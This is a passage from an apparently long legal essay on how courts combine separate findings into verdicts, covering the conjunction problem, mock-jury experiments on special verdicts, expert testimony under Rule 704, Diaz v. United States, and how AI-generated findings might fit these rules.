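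In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed that appeal judges who meet the paradox take a "metavote". They would first discuss matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent, and then vote on which method to use. This at least makes the choice explicit. But by then the judges know which result each method produces, and in the crash case the two who would clear the driver have enough votes to choose the method that clears him.

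### The conjunction problem

A judge sitting alone has no votes to count but meets a related problem whenever the evidence leaves doubt. Suppose the cyclist also sues a delivery company, which must pay if the driver was working for it at the time and drove negligently. The judge thinks each of these is 60 percent likely. Whether he was at work has little to do with how he drove, so treat the two as independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probability of the other. Then

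Pr(*A* and *B*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B*) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Each element meets the civil standard, but the claim as a whole is probably false. A third independent element at 0.6 would lower the probability to 0.216. To keep a claim with four independent elements above one half, the claimant would have to prove each to about 0.84. Criminal cases have the same difficulty. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 0.9, the probability that two independent elements are both true is 0.81 when each just meets that standard.

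The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started the long debate about this in his 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*. According to *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017), Cohen thought that proving every element was hard enough, and that it would be unfair to make claimants also prove the whole claim to the same threshold. He concluded that ordinary probability theory, which he took to describe how often repeatable events occur, does not suit trials about unique past events.

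Schwartz and Sober think the usual presentation exaggerates the problem, because most elements are not independent. The general formula is

Pr(*A* and *B*) = Pr(*A* given *B*) × Pr(*B*).

In the claim against the driver himself, evidence for one element supports the other, because careless driving tends to cause injuries. If the judge thinks it 60 percent likely that his driving caused the injuries, and 95 percent likely that he was negligent if it did, the probability of both is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the claim succeeds. Splitting an element into parts need not hurt the claimant either. Dividing negligence into a duty of care and a breach of that duty adds a number to the multiplication but hardly lowers the product, because a breach implies a duty.

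Dependence between the elements narrows the gap but does not close it, as Schwartz and Sober concede. It also means that the separate answers are not enough to determine how likely the elements are to be true together. If two elements are each 60 percent likely, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how they are related, and a verdict form with two yes answers does not record that relationship.

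### Does proving every element prove the claim?

The paradox arises only if a claimant can win by proving each element separately. Schwartz and Sober, developing an argument by the evidence scholar Dale Nance, reply that the claimant should have to prove each element and also that the whole claim is more likely than not. They checked model jury instructions from across the United States and found that only 11 of 47 civil sets and 15 of 45 criminal sets clearly told jurors to find for the claimant or convict once each element met the standard. Their count depends on some fine readings, such as taking "each" to mean "each separately" and "all" to mean "all together", but it casts doubt on the common assumption that American law is firmly committed to the rule behind the paradox.

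Special verdicts weaken this reply. A juror who answers yes on negligence and yes on causation usually has nowhere on the form to say that the claim as a whole remains doubtful. The form can therefore make it enough to prove each element separately, even where the judge's instructions do not.

Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, defends deciding element by element. He argues that a fact-finder reports degrees of belief based on the evidence, not betting odds. Belief in each side's position starts at zero. After the trial, a judge might believe to degree 0.4 that the driver was negligent and to degree 0.2 that he was not, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. The cyclist wins on that element because 0.4 exceeds 0.2. To combine elements, Clermont takes the lowest value instead of multiplying, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.6. He points out that historians accept a story made of ten facts that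 they believe to degree 0.9 each, even though multiplying would give the whole story 0.35.

This works well for matters of degree. A man who is fairly tall and fairly clever is a fairly good example of a tall, clever man, and negligence may be a matter of degree in the same way. It is less persuasive about whether the driver was at work, since he either was or wasn't. The facts in a historian's story also tend to support one another, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would be wrong anyway. If the judge's estimates of 0.6 are accurate and the elements are independent, a court that follows Clermont's rule will wrongly make the company pay in 64 of every 100 such cases, even if, as Clermont would answer, nobody will ever discover the truth in them.

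The evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo want fact-finders to compare whole explanations. On their account, jurors choose the more plausible explanation of the evidence and then check whether it contains every element. Suppose the driver was at work with probability 0.7 and negligent with probability 0.6, and the two are independent. The cyclist's account, that the driver was both at work and negligent, has a probability of 0.42. That is higher than the probability of any rival account: at work but careful (0.28), negligent but off duty (0.18), or neither (0.12).

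But the company escapes liability if any of the three rivals is true, and their probabilities add up to 0.58. Schwartz and Sober argue that if the company may add up the rival explanations, the comparison becomes the 50 percent test again, and if it may not, the cyclist can win with a claim that is probably false. Defendants also often offer no explanation at all. A drug company may argue only that the evidence does not show that its drug caused a stroke. Allen and Pardo's account probably describes jurors' thinking better than the multiplication rule does, but the arithmetic problem remains. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* similarly finds that the conjunction problem affects both approaches but does not seriously threaten accuracy under either. Schwartz and Sober know of no study showing that juries actually give verdicts to undeserving claimants in this way.

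### Choosing the rule before the answers arrive

Jurors who reach a general verdict can settle most of this informally by asking themselves whether they believe the claimant's story. Someone who receives only the separate answers cannot do this and needs a rule for combining them. The rule must specify how finely to divide the claim and whether the threshold applies to each element, to the whole claim or to both. It must also specify whether an element that passes the threshold is then treated as certain or is still treated as uncertain. If several people or AI systems have answered, the rule must specify whether to count votes on the findings or on the result.

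Suppose an AI system reports that each of two necessary facts is 60 percent likely. The claimant will win if the software marks each fact as "proved", but lose if it treats the facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get 36 percent. Asking the system how likely both facts are to be true together would help, because how they are related is itself a question of fact. But even if 36 percent were exactly right, it would not show whether the claimant should win. That depends on whether the law requires her to prove the whole claim or only each of its parts, which in turn depends on how the law weighs wrongly making a defendant pay against wrongly denying an injured person compensation. People have to make that choice, and they should make it before they see the system's answers, while they don't know whom it will favor.

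## What experiments show about separating findings from outcomes

Rules for combining answers are based on the assumption that jurors would answer the same way whichever verdict form they filled in. Psychologists can test this by giving several groups the same trial but different forms. The participants are usually mock jurors, volunteers or paid recruits who read, hear or watch an invented case and then decide it. When Sood searched in 2021, she found only two published studies of the effects of verdict forms: a laboratory experiment about a civil case and a field study of real trials.

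### The early evidence

In the laboratory experiment, which Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler published in 1990, mock jurors watched a video of a trial for defamation, the wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Some gave a general verdict, and others gave a special verdict by answering a set of factual questions. Burd, Hans, Phalen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Decisions?*, report that the two groups decided liability similarly, but that those who gave special verdicts awarded more in compensatory damages, the money meant to make up for a loss.

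The similar liability decisions may also be a coincidence. Wiggins and Breckler thought two biases could have cancelled out. A long list of questions gives the plaintiff more ways to lose, but the plaintiff in their case made two separate defamation claims, which may have made the defendant look worse.

In the field study, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod questioned people who had served on real juries. Those who had used what the researchers called a special verdict form liked it and were more likely to feel that they had reached the correct decision. But jurors can feel sure of a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that the form made their decisions more accurate.

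A bulletin from the MLRC (1988), a group that supports media defendants, describes a real libel trial in which at least half the jurors, including everyone the group's researchers interviewed, favored the defendant when deliberations began. After working carefully through the judge's written instructions and a special verdict form, the jurors unanimously concluded that the law required a verdict for the plaintiff, and they awarded $1.25 million. An appeal court reversed the judgment as legally wrong, and the researchers blamed parts of the judge's instructions for misleading the jury. Step-by-step questions can evidently overcome jurors' preferences, but jurors who follow them faithfully will also follow any mistakes they contain.

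### Two defamation trials

Burd and colleagues based two new experiments on the case Wiggins and Breckler had used. In that case, a woman worked as a maid for a man who implied that she had stolen an expensive piece of jewelry, which later turned up in his home. She claimed that he then repeated the allegations to the manager of a country club where she hoped to work.

In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary of the case online and decided it alone. One group gave a general verdict. Two others also wrote reasons, either before or after deciding. The remaining 71 people answered four questions without saying who should win. The plaintiff won only if a juror answered yes to the first three and no to the last.

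| Question | Answers that favored the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Did she prove that he made a defamatory statement against her? | 67.6% (yes) |
| Did she prove that the statement injured her? | 67.6% (yes) |
| Did she prove malice or reckless disregard for her interests? | 49.3% (yes) |
| Did he prove that the statement was true? | 83.1% (no) |

Three of the four questions went clearly in her favor. But a juror who doubted malice could not find the defendant liable, so at most 49.3 percent of the group could have done so. Of the 71 jurors, 27 (38 percent) did. The paper's totals imply that about 76 percent of jurors in the other three groups combined found for her.

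Burd and colleagues report an odds ratio of 12.94, meaning that the odds of a finding for the plaintiff were 12.94 times as high with a plain general verdict as with a special one. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The special verdict form roughly halved the share of jurors who found for her, from 76 percent with a general verdict to 38 percent, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. The larger ratio leaves out the two groups that wrote reasons, and it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for jurors' impressions of the parties, which they reported only after deciding.

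There are two explanations for this. The first is that some jurors who gave general verdicts skipped or forgot an element, and the special verdict made jurors apply the law. The researchers assigned people to the forms at random, so the groups probably began with similar views about malice. If only half of the jurors who gave general verdicts believed that she had proved malice, then at least a quarter of them found for her without accepting everything the law required.

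Burd and colleagues lean towards the other explanation, that jurors who can name the winner start from an intuition and bend their view of the evidence to fit it. Such jurors would have answered yes on malice if asked. They weren't asked, because none of the four groups used a general verdict with questions, the form that could best have settled the matter. But jurors in all four groups rated the strength of the two sides' cases about equally, which counts against this explanation, because jurors who had bent the evidence in the plaintiff's favor should have thought the plaintiff's case stronger.

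The paper also suggests that the special-verdict jurors did not realize what effect their answers would have. This is plausible for some of them, since four wrote that the plaintiff had not proved a defamatory statement but had proved that the defamatory statement injured her. But the form included instructions on whether to go on to damages, depending on their answers, so an attentive juror could have worked out which answers the plaintiff needed.

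To test whether any of the forms reduced racial bias, the researchers called the plaintiff Latoya Jackson in half the summaries and Jennifer Becker in the rest. They found no effect of race on verdicts or damages, but the experiment provides little evidence about prejudice because 44 percent of the participants failed a question about the plaintiff's race. The form did not affect damages either, although Wiggins and Breckler had found that it did.

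The second experiment was more like a trial. Participants listened over Zoom to a recording about 75 minutes long, saw photographs of the people involved, and then deliberated in groups. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 292, but after exclusions the analysis covers 220 jurors in 49 juries. Some juries gave a general verdict, which had to be unanimous. The others answered the same four questions by majority vote and wrote down their reasons and the evidence they relied on.

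| Form | Liable | Deadlocked | Not liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict (22 juries) | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Special verdict with reasons (27 juries) | 2 | Not possible | 25 |

Before deliberating, 43 percent of the jurors in the first row and 48 percent of those in the second privately favored the defendant. Of the juries that gave general verdicts, 41 percent cleared him, compared with 93 percent of those that gave special verdicts.

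Unlike the others, the special-verdict juries answered questions, gave reasons and could decide by majority, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one difference. The voting rule alone could matter a good deal. If all eight deadlocked juries had been able to decide by majority and had cleared the defendant, the total clearing the defendant would have been 17 of the 22, or 77 percent. With so few juries, the remaining gap could easily be chance. Burd and colleagues left the deadlocked juries out of their statistical test and obtained a *p*-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.01 to 1.13, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

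Most of the special-verdict juries stopped at the first question, because only 10 of the 27 agreed that the woman had proved a defamatory statement. "Defamatory" is a legal label, like "negligent" in the crash case, so these jurors were still deciding a mixed question of fact and law. The result might have been different if the experiment had asked jurors only what the man had said to the manager and left a judge to decide whether it was defamatory.

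### Mercy and the defendant's religion

Sood has since run experiments on verdict forms in criminal cases, published as *Verdict Format on Trial* in the Vanderbilt Law Review (2026). As in her survey, she uses "special verdict" for something closer to a general verdict with questions.

Burd and colleagues report that the questions in the first experiment did not help participants understand the law, but those who answered them acquitted more often. The higher acquittal rate contradicts the *Spock* court's prediction that a step-by-step form would push jurors towards conviction. It is consistent with Sood's survey, in which very few lawyers expected the questions to help prosecutors.

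The second case was a mercy killing, chosen because jurors might acquit out of sympathy. Participants who gave a general verdict were more likely to convict the defendant of a lesser crime than those who answered questions first, but only if he was a white or Black Christian. The verdict form made no such difference if he was a Muslim. Burd and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that special verdicts may produce more leniency, though only for some defendants. But convicting someone of a lesser crime is lenient if the alternative is a murder conviction. The second result might therefore mean that the general verdict let jurors show mercy, and that they showed it to Christians. If so, it would partly support both sides of the debate, since a jury that is free to soften the law can also choose which defendants benefit.

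### How a preferred outcome affects the facts

There is good evidence that jurors' preferences can distort their findings, as Frank feared when he recommended special verdicts.

In a study published in 2001, Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave mock jurors evidence in civil and criminal cases and tracked how they interpreted it. Jurors who already leaned towards one side read new evidence as favoring that side, even after being warned not to. The more confident they were in the verdict they leaned towards, the more they did this.

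Dan Simon, a law professor, explains this with a general theory he calls coherence-based reasoning. In a hard case the evidence points both ways, which makes people uncomfortable. As they begin to prefer one conclusion, they come to see the evidence for it as stronger and the evidence against it as weaker, until the choice looks obvious. Simon writes that premises and facts "both determine conclusions and are affected by them in return". In the crash case, a juror who has come to think the driver reckless may find the bystander who said 50 miles an hour more believable than before, even though the juror has learned nothing new about the bystander.

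Knowing the outcome can even alter what jurors remember. Diamond and Casper (1992), in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, describe earlier experiments in which mock jurors heard a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Some learned that the search had uncovered evidence of a crime, which has no bearing on what the police knew beforehand. These jurors were more likely to recall "facts" that helped the police, such as the officers' experience or their informant's reliability, though no witness had testified about either.

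Political and cultural values can have a similar effect. For *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 202 Americans the same video of a demonstration that the police had broken up. They told half the viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the other half that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a recruitment center. Viewers who were given the same description but held opposing values disagreed about what they had seen, including whether the protesters had blocked and threatened passers-by.

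Kahan and two colleagues had earlier studied the video in *Scott v. Harris*, a 2007 case about a police officer who ended a chase by ramming the fleeing driver's car, leaving the driver paralyzed. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices thought the footage so clear that no reasonable jury could find for the driver. When the researchers showed it to about 1,350 Americans, most agreed with the Court, but Black, poorer and more liberal viewers were more likely to disagree. The study shows that a judge can mistake a contested judgment for a plain fact. It doesn't show that everyone who disagreed had misperceived the chase, because part of the disagreement was about whether the danger justified the ramming, which is a mixed question.

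These studies establish that preferences influence findings, but not that taking away fact-finders' power over the outcome prevents this. The best evidence that it does comes from research on injuries. The severity of the cyclist's injuries should not affect whether the driver is found careless, since the same careless driving might break her wrist or her neck. Yet Greene and Bornstein (2000) report experiments in which mock jurors were more likely to hold a defendant liable when the plaintiff was badly hurt. In Brian Bornstein's experiments, this effect essentially disappeared when jurors had no power to award damages. He concluded that jurors had been finding liability because they wanted to compensate the victim or punish the defendant.

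If Bornstein is right, fact-finders have less reason to shade the facts when they don't control the outcome. This is the most encouraging result for separation in this literature, though it concerns liability as a whole, not narrow findings such as speed. Fact-finders may also shade the facts less in real cases. Greene and Bornstein cite a 1992 study by Taragin and colleagues in which severely injured plaintiffs were no more likely than others to win on liability, although those who won received more.

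People can also keep some kinds of evidence apart when a court gives them a single, clear job. In one experiment that Greene helped run, mock jurors learned that liability was settled and that they only had to set damages. Legally, compensation should depend on the injury, while punitive damages, which punish the defendant, should depend on how badly the defendant behaved. The jurors mostly followed this rule. They awarded higher punitive damages for worse conduct but did not raise compensation because of it.

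The timing of a special verdict form probably matters. Carlson and Russo's jurors distorted evidence as they received it, so a form given to jurors at the end of a trial comes after most of the distortion has happened. Jurors who know from the start that they will be asked only about speed may listen differently.

### Whether giving reasons helps

Some legal systems, including Spain's, try to constrain fact-finders by making them give reasons for their findings. Much psychological research casts doubt on whether this works, because people are often unaware of what influenced them and give a plausible reason instead. Jurors who settle on a verdict first may then write reasons just to defend it.

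A 2018 study by Zhuang Liu varied when judges in China wrote their reasons. Emotion affected their judgments substantially less if they had to write reasons before deciding. Writing reasons afterwards did not reduce emotion's effect. This result is useful for designing procedures because most countries that require reasons collect them after the vote.

Burd and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their first experiment and did not find one. Jurors who gave reasons before a general verdict decided much like those who gave them afterwards. But the defamation case stirred little emotion for the reasons to counteract. The average fear score, for example, was near the bottom of the scale. The participants were also laypeople, not judges. The two studies are compatible, and Liu's remains the better evidence about cases that make people angry.

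### Hiding the effect of the answers

Diamond and Casper use "blindfolding" for rules like Minnesota's, which keep jurors from learning how their answers will affect the outcome. They point out that blindfolding works badly when jurors already have expectations. In a car crash case, the parties usually may not tell the jury whether the driver is insured, but most American states require drivers to have insurance, and jurors know it. If the driver has almost no insurance, a blindfolded jury may award a large sum because it believes an insurance company will pay.

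Jurors also guess about other things they haven't been told. When Goodman, Greene and Loftus asked jurors in 1989 what they had considered in setting damages, 20 percent mentioned the plaintiff's legal fees and 12 percent mentioned taxes on the award. Judges usually say nothing about either. Greene and Bornstein note that most compensation for personal injury is not taxed as income, so some of these jurors may have adjusted for a tax the plaintiff would not owe.

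Diamond and Casper tested blindfolding with a video of a price-fixing trial. American law triples the damages in private price-fixing lawsuits, and courts have traditionally kept this from jurors for fear that they would lower their awards to compensate. The researchers varied what jurors heard about the tripling and found that they were more likely to follow the judge's instructions when the judge explained the reason for them. This suggests that courts would do better to tell jurors about the tripling and explain the instructions than to say nothing. However, the experiment was about a sum of money, and jurors may respond differently when they learn that one answer about malice will decide the whole case.

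Wiggins and Breckler thought special verdicts were more likely to favor one party when jurors did not know the legal consequences of their answers. The defamation experiments fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because Burd and colleagues never asked jurors what verdict they thought they had given. They recommend that later studies ask this. The obvious test is to give two groups of jurors the same special verdict and tell only one group how each answer affects the result.

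Criminal juries in most American courts decide whether to convict without knowing what the sentence would be. Epps and Ortman argue in *The Informed Jury* that this confines jurors to a narrow fact-finding role, and that jurors who authorize punishment ought to know what it will be. Their objection concerns authority, so it would stand even if not knowing the sentence made jurors' findings more accurate.

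### The case for judging the whole story

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave the main reason for thinking that separate questions might make fact-finding worse. In their story model, jurors build a narrative as they listen, rather than sorting the evidence under legal headings, and they supply motives and causes where the witnesses leave gaps. A juror in the crash case might settle on a story in which the driver was late for work and took a familiar bend too fast. Jurors then compare their story with the available verdicts and choose the verdict that fits best.

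In an experiment published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence either as a story, in the order of events, or sorted by legal issue. Those who heard the story made decisions more in line with the weight of the evidence and were more confident in them. Burd and colleagues think a special verdict may harm decisions in a similar way, because it also breaks the case into pieces.

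This analogy is limited because Pennington and Hastie changed how jurors heard the evidence, while a special verdict changes only what jurors write down at the end, when they may already have a coherent story to draw on. In both defamation experiments, jurors' overall impressions of the two sides' cases predicted their decisions, which suggests that people still rely heavily on such impressions when they answer separate questions.

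Stories also carry the risk that Simon describes. Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors sometimes remembered evidence that nobody had presented, because it fit their story. Phoebe Ellsworth, who studied jury deliberations, found that groups might never discuss an important topic if it mattered only to a verdict that no member supported. A written question about that topic would at least make them discuss it.

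The story model supports letting witnesses and lawyers present a case as a connected whole. It gives weaker support to the general verdict, because a court could let jurors hear a story and form their own, then ask them whether each part of it was proved.

### Whether separation makes verdicts more accurate

The form clearly can change who wins. In the defamation experiments and in Sood's first experiment, the change favored defendants. It is much harder to say whether the changed verdicts were better, because none of these experiments compared the jurors' answers with a known truth.

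Burd and colleagues describe their case as ambiguous and suggest that one might therefore expect each side to win about half the time. By that measure, the special verdict did better than the other forms in the first experiment, since 38 percent is closer to half than 76 percent. But the measure is doubtful, because the plaintiff had the burden of proof on the first three questions and should have lost if the evidence on any of them was evenly balanced.

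Jurors' understanding of the law is easier to test. *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"* (Nepveu, 2003) sums up earlier research as showing that juries are "good at facts but bad at law". Jurors often answer about 75 percent of questions about the facts of a case correctly, but they recall the judge's instructions correctly only about half the time. Deliberation tends to correct mistakes of fact and to reinforce mistakes about the instructions. These findings are a reasonable argument for giving jurors less law to apply, but they do not yet show that special verdicts achieve this, since jurors asked about "malice" or a "defamatory" statement must still apply a legal definition. The questions in Sood's first experiment also did not improve understanding.

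Separation may make juries more consistent with one another, though not necessarily more accurate. Shea Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, ran a mock product-liability trial with 59 groups of five to seven jurors. When groups decided compensation and punishment in separate stages, their compensatory awards varied less and were less often extremely high.

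An experiment on the timing of instructions comes closer to testing accuracy. In a 1993 study that Greene and Bornstein describe, ForsterLee and colleagues gave mock jurors a case with several plaintiffs whose injuries differed in severity. Jurors who heard the rules on compensation before the evidence gave the most to the worst injured and the least to the least injured. Jurors who heard the rules after the evidence did not distinguish between the plaintiffs in this way. The researchers could call the first group's awards better because they had built the correct ranking into the case.

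None of these studies of verdict forms checked participants' findings against a known fact. A researcher could stage a collision at a measured speed, film the witnesses' honest but conflicting accounts, and test whether people who decide only the speed estimate it more accurately than people who also decide who pays.

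## Experts who may report facts but not legal conclusions

Courts already rely on people who know more than the jury about part of a case but may not decide it. Most witnesses report what they saw or heard, but an expert witness may also give an opinion about events they never saw. In *Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b)*, Reilly (2015) traces this practice back to at least the end of the eighteenth century. In the crash case, an engineer might study the skid marks and the damaged bicycle and estimate that the car was going 45 miles an hour. The jurors can accept or reject that figure, and they decide whether the driver was careless. An AI fact-finder would be in much the same position as the engineer.

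### The ban on answering the ultimate issue

By the late 1800s, several American states barred witnesses from stating a conclusion on an ultimate issue, a question the jury must answer to decide the case. The ban covered factual conclusions as well as legal ones. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the ultimate issue in a murder trial might be who fired the gun. Judges worried that if witnesses answered such questions, jurors would have "no other duty but that of recording" the answers. Witnesses could still testify to almost everything leading up to the ultimate issue. In an 1899 Iowa case, a witness could describe the condition of a woman's mind when she made her will, but could not say whether she had the mental capacity to make one.

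The ban produced some strange testimony. *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2010) includes examples from the notes of the drafters of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Doctors sometimes had to testify that an accident "might" or "could" have caused an injury when they believed that it had, and the party who called them then risked a ruling that "might" was too weak to support a verdict. An expert could call a defendant sane or insane but could not say whether he was able to tell right from wrong, although "insane" is the more legal description. Courts also ignored the ban when they needed the evidence, letting witnesses give opinions on whether someone was drunk, whose handwriting was on a document and how fast a car was going.

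Wigmore dismissed the idea that a witness could usurp the jury's role as "empty rhetoric". He was right in a formal sense, because a jury can always disbelieve a witness. Jurors who know no chemistry, however, have little choice but to believe a chemist who identifies a powder as cocaine, even though the identity of the drug is an element of the crime. The old ban would have excluded the chemist's opinion, which the jury needed most. *Ultimate Issue Rule* uses this example to show why a court may need an expert to answer the very question the jury must decide.

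Rule 704 ended the ban in federal courts when it took effect in 1975. Under what is now Rule 704(a), an opinion is not objectionable "just because it embraces an ultimate issue".

### What experts still may not say

An expert opinion must still help the jury, and the drafters expected this requirement to exclude opinions that "merely tell the jury what result to reach". In their example of a dispute over a will, a lawyer may not ask an expert whether the dead man "had capacity to make a will", but may ask whether he understood what property he owned and who his natural heirs were, and whether he could form a rational plan for dividing it.

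The permitted question is the legal test for capacity, written out in full. An expert who answers yes to each part has given the conclusion to anyone who knows the test, which leaves the jury very little to decide. The rule still protects the jury from an expert's hidden mistake about the law, because a psychiatrist may use the word "capacity" in a medical sense that differs from the legal one, and the longer question exposes the difference.

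State courts have applied a similar rule to negligence. Oregon adopted the federal wording in 1981, and in 1985 its appeal court held that a witness should not have given an opinion on whether the defendants were negligent. The court treated this as an opinion on who should win, according to the case notes in OregonLaws' *Rule 704. Opinion on ultimate issue*. Under this rule, the engineer in the crash case could say that the car was going 45 and that no car going faster than 35 can stop within the visible distance on that bend, but not that the driver was careless. The jury would still have a real decision to make, since a reasonable person may sometimes drive faster than the ideal speed, but the two numbers would be strong evidence of carelessness.

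In 1984 Congress added a stricter limit, Rule 704(b), under which an expert in a criminal case may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defense. Congress added it after the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Ronald Reagan and three other men in 1981. Experts for both sides told the jury whether he had been insane, and the jury surprised many people by finding him not guilty by reason of insanity.

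Rule 704(b) departs from the line between fact and law. It bars experts from saying what a defendant knew, even though that is a question of fact, just as the speed of the car is. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in *Diaz*, explained this bar by the moral weight of the question, since a conviction is the gravest condemnation a society makes and usually depends on what was in the defendant's mind.

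*Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts a discussion, held before Congress acted, of an imaginary mother who kills her child believing she is killing the devil. Seymour Halleck, a psychiatrist, said the expert's job was to report whether she had truly mistaken her victim's identity. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether that finding would "necessarily" settle whether she had intended to kill her child. In a case like hers, it nearly does. Barring experts from stating the legal conclusion protects the jury's role only if the facts they report leave more than one conclusion possible.

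### What most drug couriers know

In August 2020, Delilah Diaz drove a car from Mexico to a U.S. border crossing. An officer who tried to roll down a rear window heard a crunch in the door, and a search turned up just over 54 pounds of methamphetamine, worth about $368,550. Diaz was guilty only if she knew about the drugs. She said she did not, and that the car belonged to her boyfriend. She said she had seen him two or three times at most and did not know his phone number or where he lived.

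The prosecution called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had played no part in her case, as an expert on drug-trafficking organizations. The trial judge barred him from testifying that all couriers know what they are carrying but let him testify about most couriers. Flood told the jury that "in most circumstances, the driver knows". He explained that an organization using an unwitting driver could not be sure where the drugs would end up and would have to recover them without being noticed. Under cross-examination, he agreed that some organizations do use unwitting drivers. The jury convicted Diaz. Before sentencing, she admitted that she had invented the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs previously. The judge sentenced her to seven years in prison.

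The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Rule 704(b) covers only opinions about the defendant, and that a statement about most couriers leaves open whether Diaz was like most couriers. Flood would have broken the rule if he had said that all couriers know, because "all" includes Diaz. Thomas also relied on the rule's structure, in which part (b) is an exception to part (a), and part (a) allows opinions that include an ultimate issue. He reasoned that the exception could not sensibly ban the wider class of opinions that merely relate to such an issue.

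Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought this made the rule pointless. Everyone agreed that Flood could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew". Flood instead said that most people in Diaz's position know, and the prosecutor urged the jury to find that she was like most people. Gorsuch saw no real difference between that and saying she most likely knew. He asked what the Court would do when an expert testified that 99 percent of couriers know.

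A little arithmetic shows how much that number matters. By Bayes' rule,

odds that this courier knew = odds for couriers in general × strength of the other evidence.

The strength of the other evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if she knew than if she did not. Suppose it strongly favors her and is ten times more likely if she did not know, so its strength is 0.1. If 60 percent of couriers know, the odds that she knew are 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, a probability of about 13 percent. If 99 percent know, the odds are 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, a probability of about 91 percent. If all of them know, no evidence in her favor can make any difference.

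Thomas was therefore right that "most" leaves the jury a step that "all" removes. But if "most" means 99 percent, that step is very small, and his opinion does not specify when a generalization becomes too strong. Flood gave no percentage, so each juror had to guess whether "most" meant 60 or 99. The reliability of Flood's claim was also doubtful. Gorsuch pointed out that government experts used to testify that all couriers know, until evidence of unwitting couriers forced prosecutors to back away from that claim. He also noticed that the reasoning can be circular, because each conviction won with such testimony can become part of the experience on which the next expert relies.

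The dissent's reading also has problems. Gorsuch would exclude any expert opinion "concerning" whether the defendant had the required mental state. Diaz had called a car mechanic who testified that a driver could not have known or suspected that the drugs were there. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that Diaz herself accepted that this reading would exclude the mechanic's testimony. It might also exclude a psychiatrist's testimony that people with severe schizophrenia who commit violence often do not appreciate that it is wrong. Jackson thought jurors needed such help because many misunderstand mental illness.

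Gorsuch also argued that if Flood's opinion was not about Diaz's mental state, it could not be relevant to it. This argument is weaker, because the engineer's estimate of 45 miles an hour is relevant to whether the driver was careless without being an opinion on carelessness.

The majority's reading of the text is probably the better one, though the dissent probably describes more accurately what happens in the jury room. Rothstein concluded in *Expert Testimony Ruling Expands Evidence Options for Both Sides* that the decision had reduced Rule 704(b) "almost to a nullity", because a well-advised expert can easily find wording that avoids it. A judge who wanted to leave more to the jury could have let Flood explain why traffickers avoid unwitting drivers, but not how often couriers know they are carrying drugs. Jurors could then have tested his reasoning against the facts, which is hard to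 do with a statement that most couriers know.

### How far jurors defer to experts

The rules on expert testimony assume that jurors may defer to experts too easily. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, describes a paradox she and Michael Saks identified, in which jurors need an expert because they lack the expert's knowledge but must also judge whether the expert is right.

General testimony like Flood's can change verdicts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes experiments in which experts told mock jurors about conditions that lead eyewitnesses to identify the wrong person. When a witness had identified the defendant under those conditions, jurors who heard the expert convicted less often. They may have been reasoning well rather than deferring too much to the expert, since the testimony gave them a sound reason to doubt the witness.

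There is less evidence that jurors can tell a knowledgeable expert from a weaker one. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) reports an experiment that varied how much a forensic expert appeared to know. The differences were statistically significant but of little practical use in predicting what mock jurors decided.

Jurors can also give experts too little weight. In a mock trial involving DNA from hairs, Hans and her colleagues found that people who worried about the dangers of science understood the evidence less accurately. Still, in a large survey of real trials, judges said they would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78 percent of cases, both civil and criminal. This suggests that jurors are not helpless when they hear from experts, though it does not show that their verdicts were right, since judges make mistakes too.

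The best direct test suggests that stopping the expert one step short of the legal conclusion does not help. Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, gave participants one of ten versions of an insanity case. Experts testified for the defense, the prosecution, both or neither. Some only diagnosed the defendant, others went one step short of the legal conclusion, and the rest stated it. How far the experts went had no effect on the pattern of verdicts. Fulero and Finkel found some evidence that jurors inferred the missing conclusion or wrongly remembered hearing it.

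One experiment that found no effect doesn't prove that there is none, and the study concerned insanity rather than what a courier knew. But the suggested explanation is plausible, and it would apply to written reports too. A person who reads an AI system's findings on speed, rain and braking might later remember the system as having found the driver careless.

### Proposed Rule 707

The experts discussed so far are people whom a lawyer can question. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has spent more than three years considering how to handle expert opinions that come from a machine. Its proposal concerns AI output that a party offers as evidence, not a judge's own use of AI.

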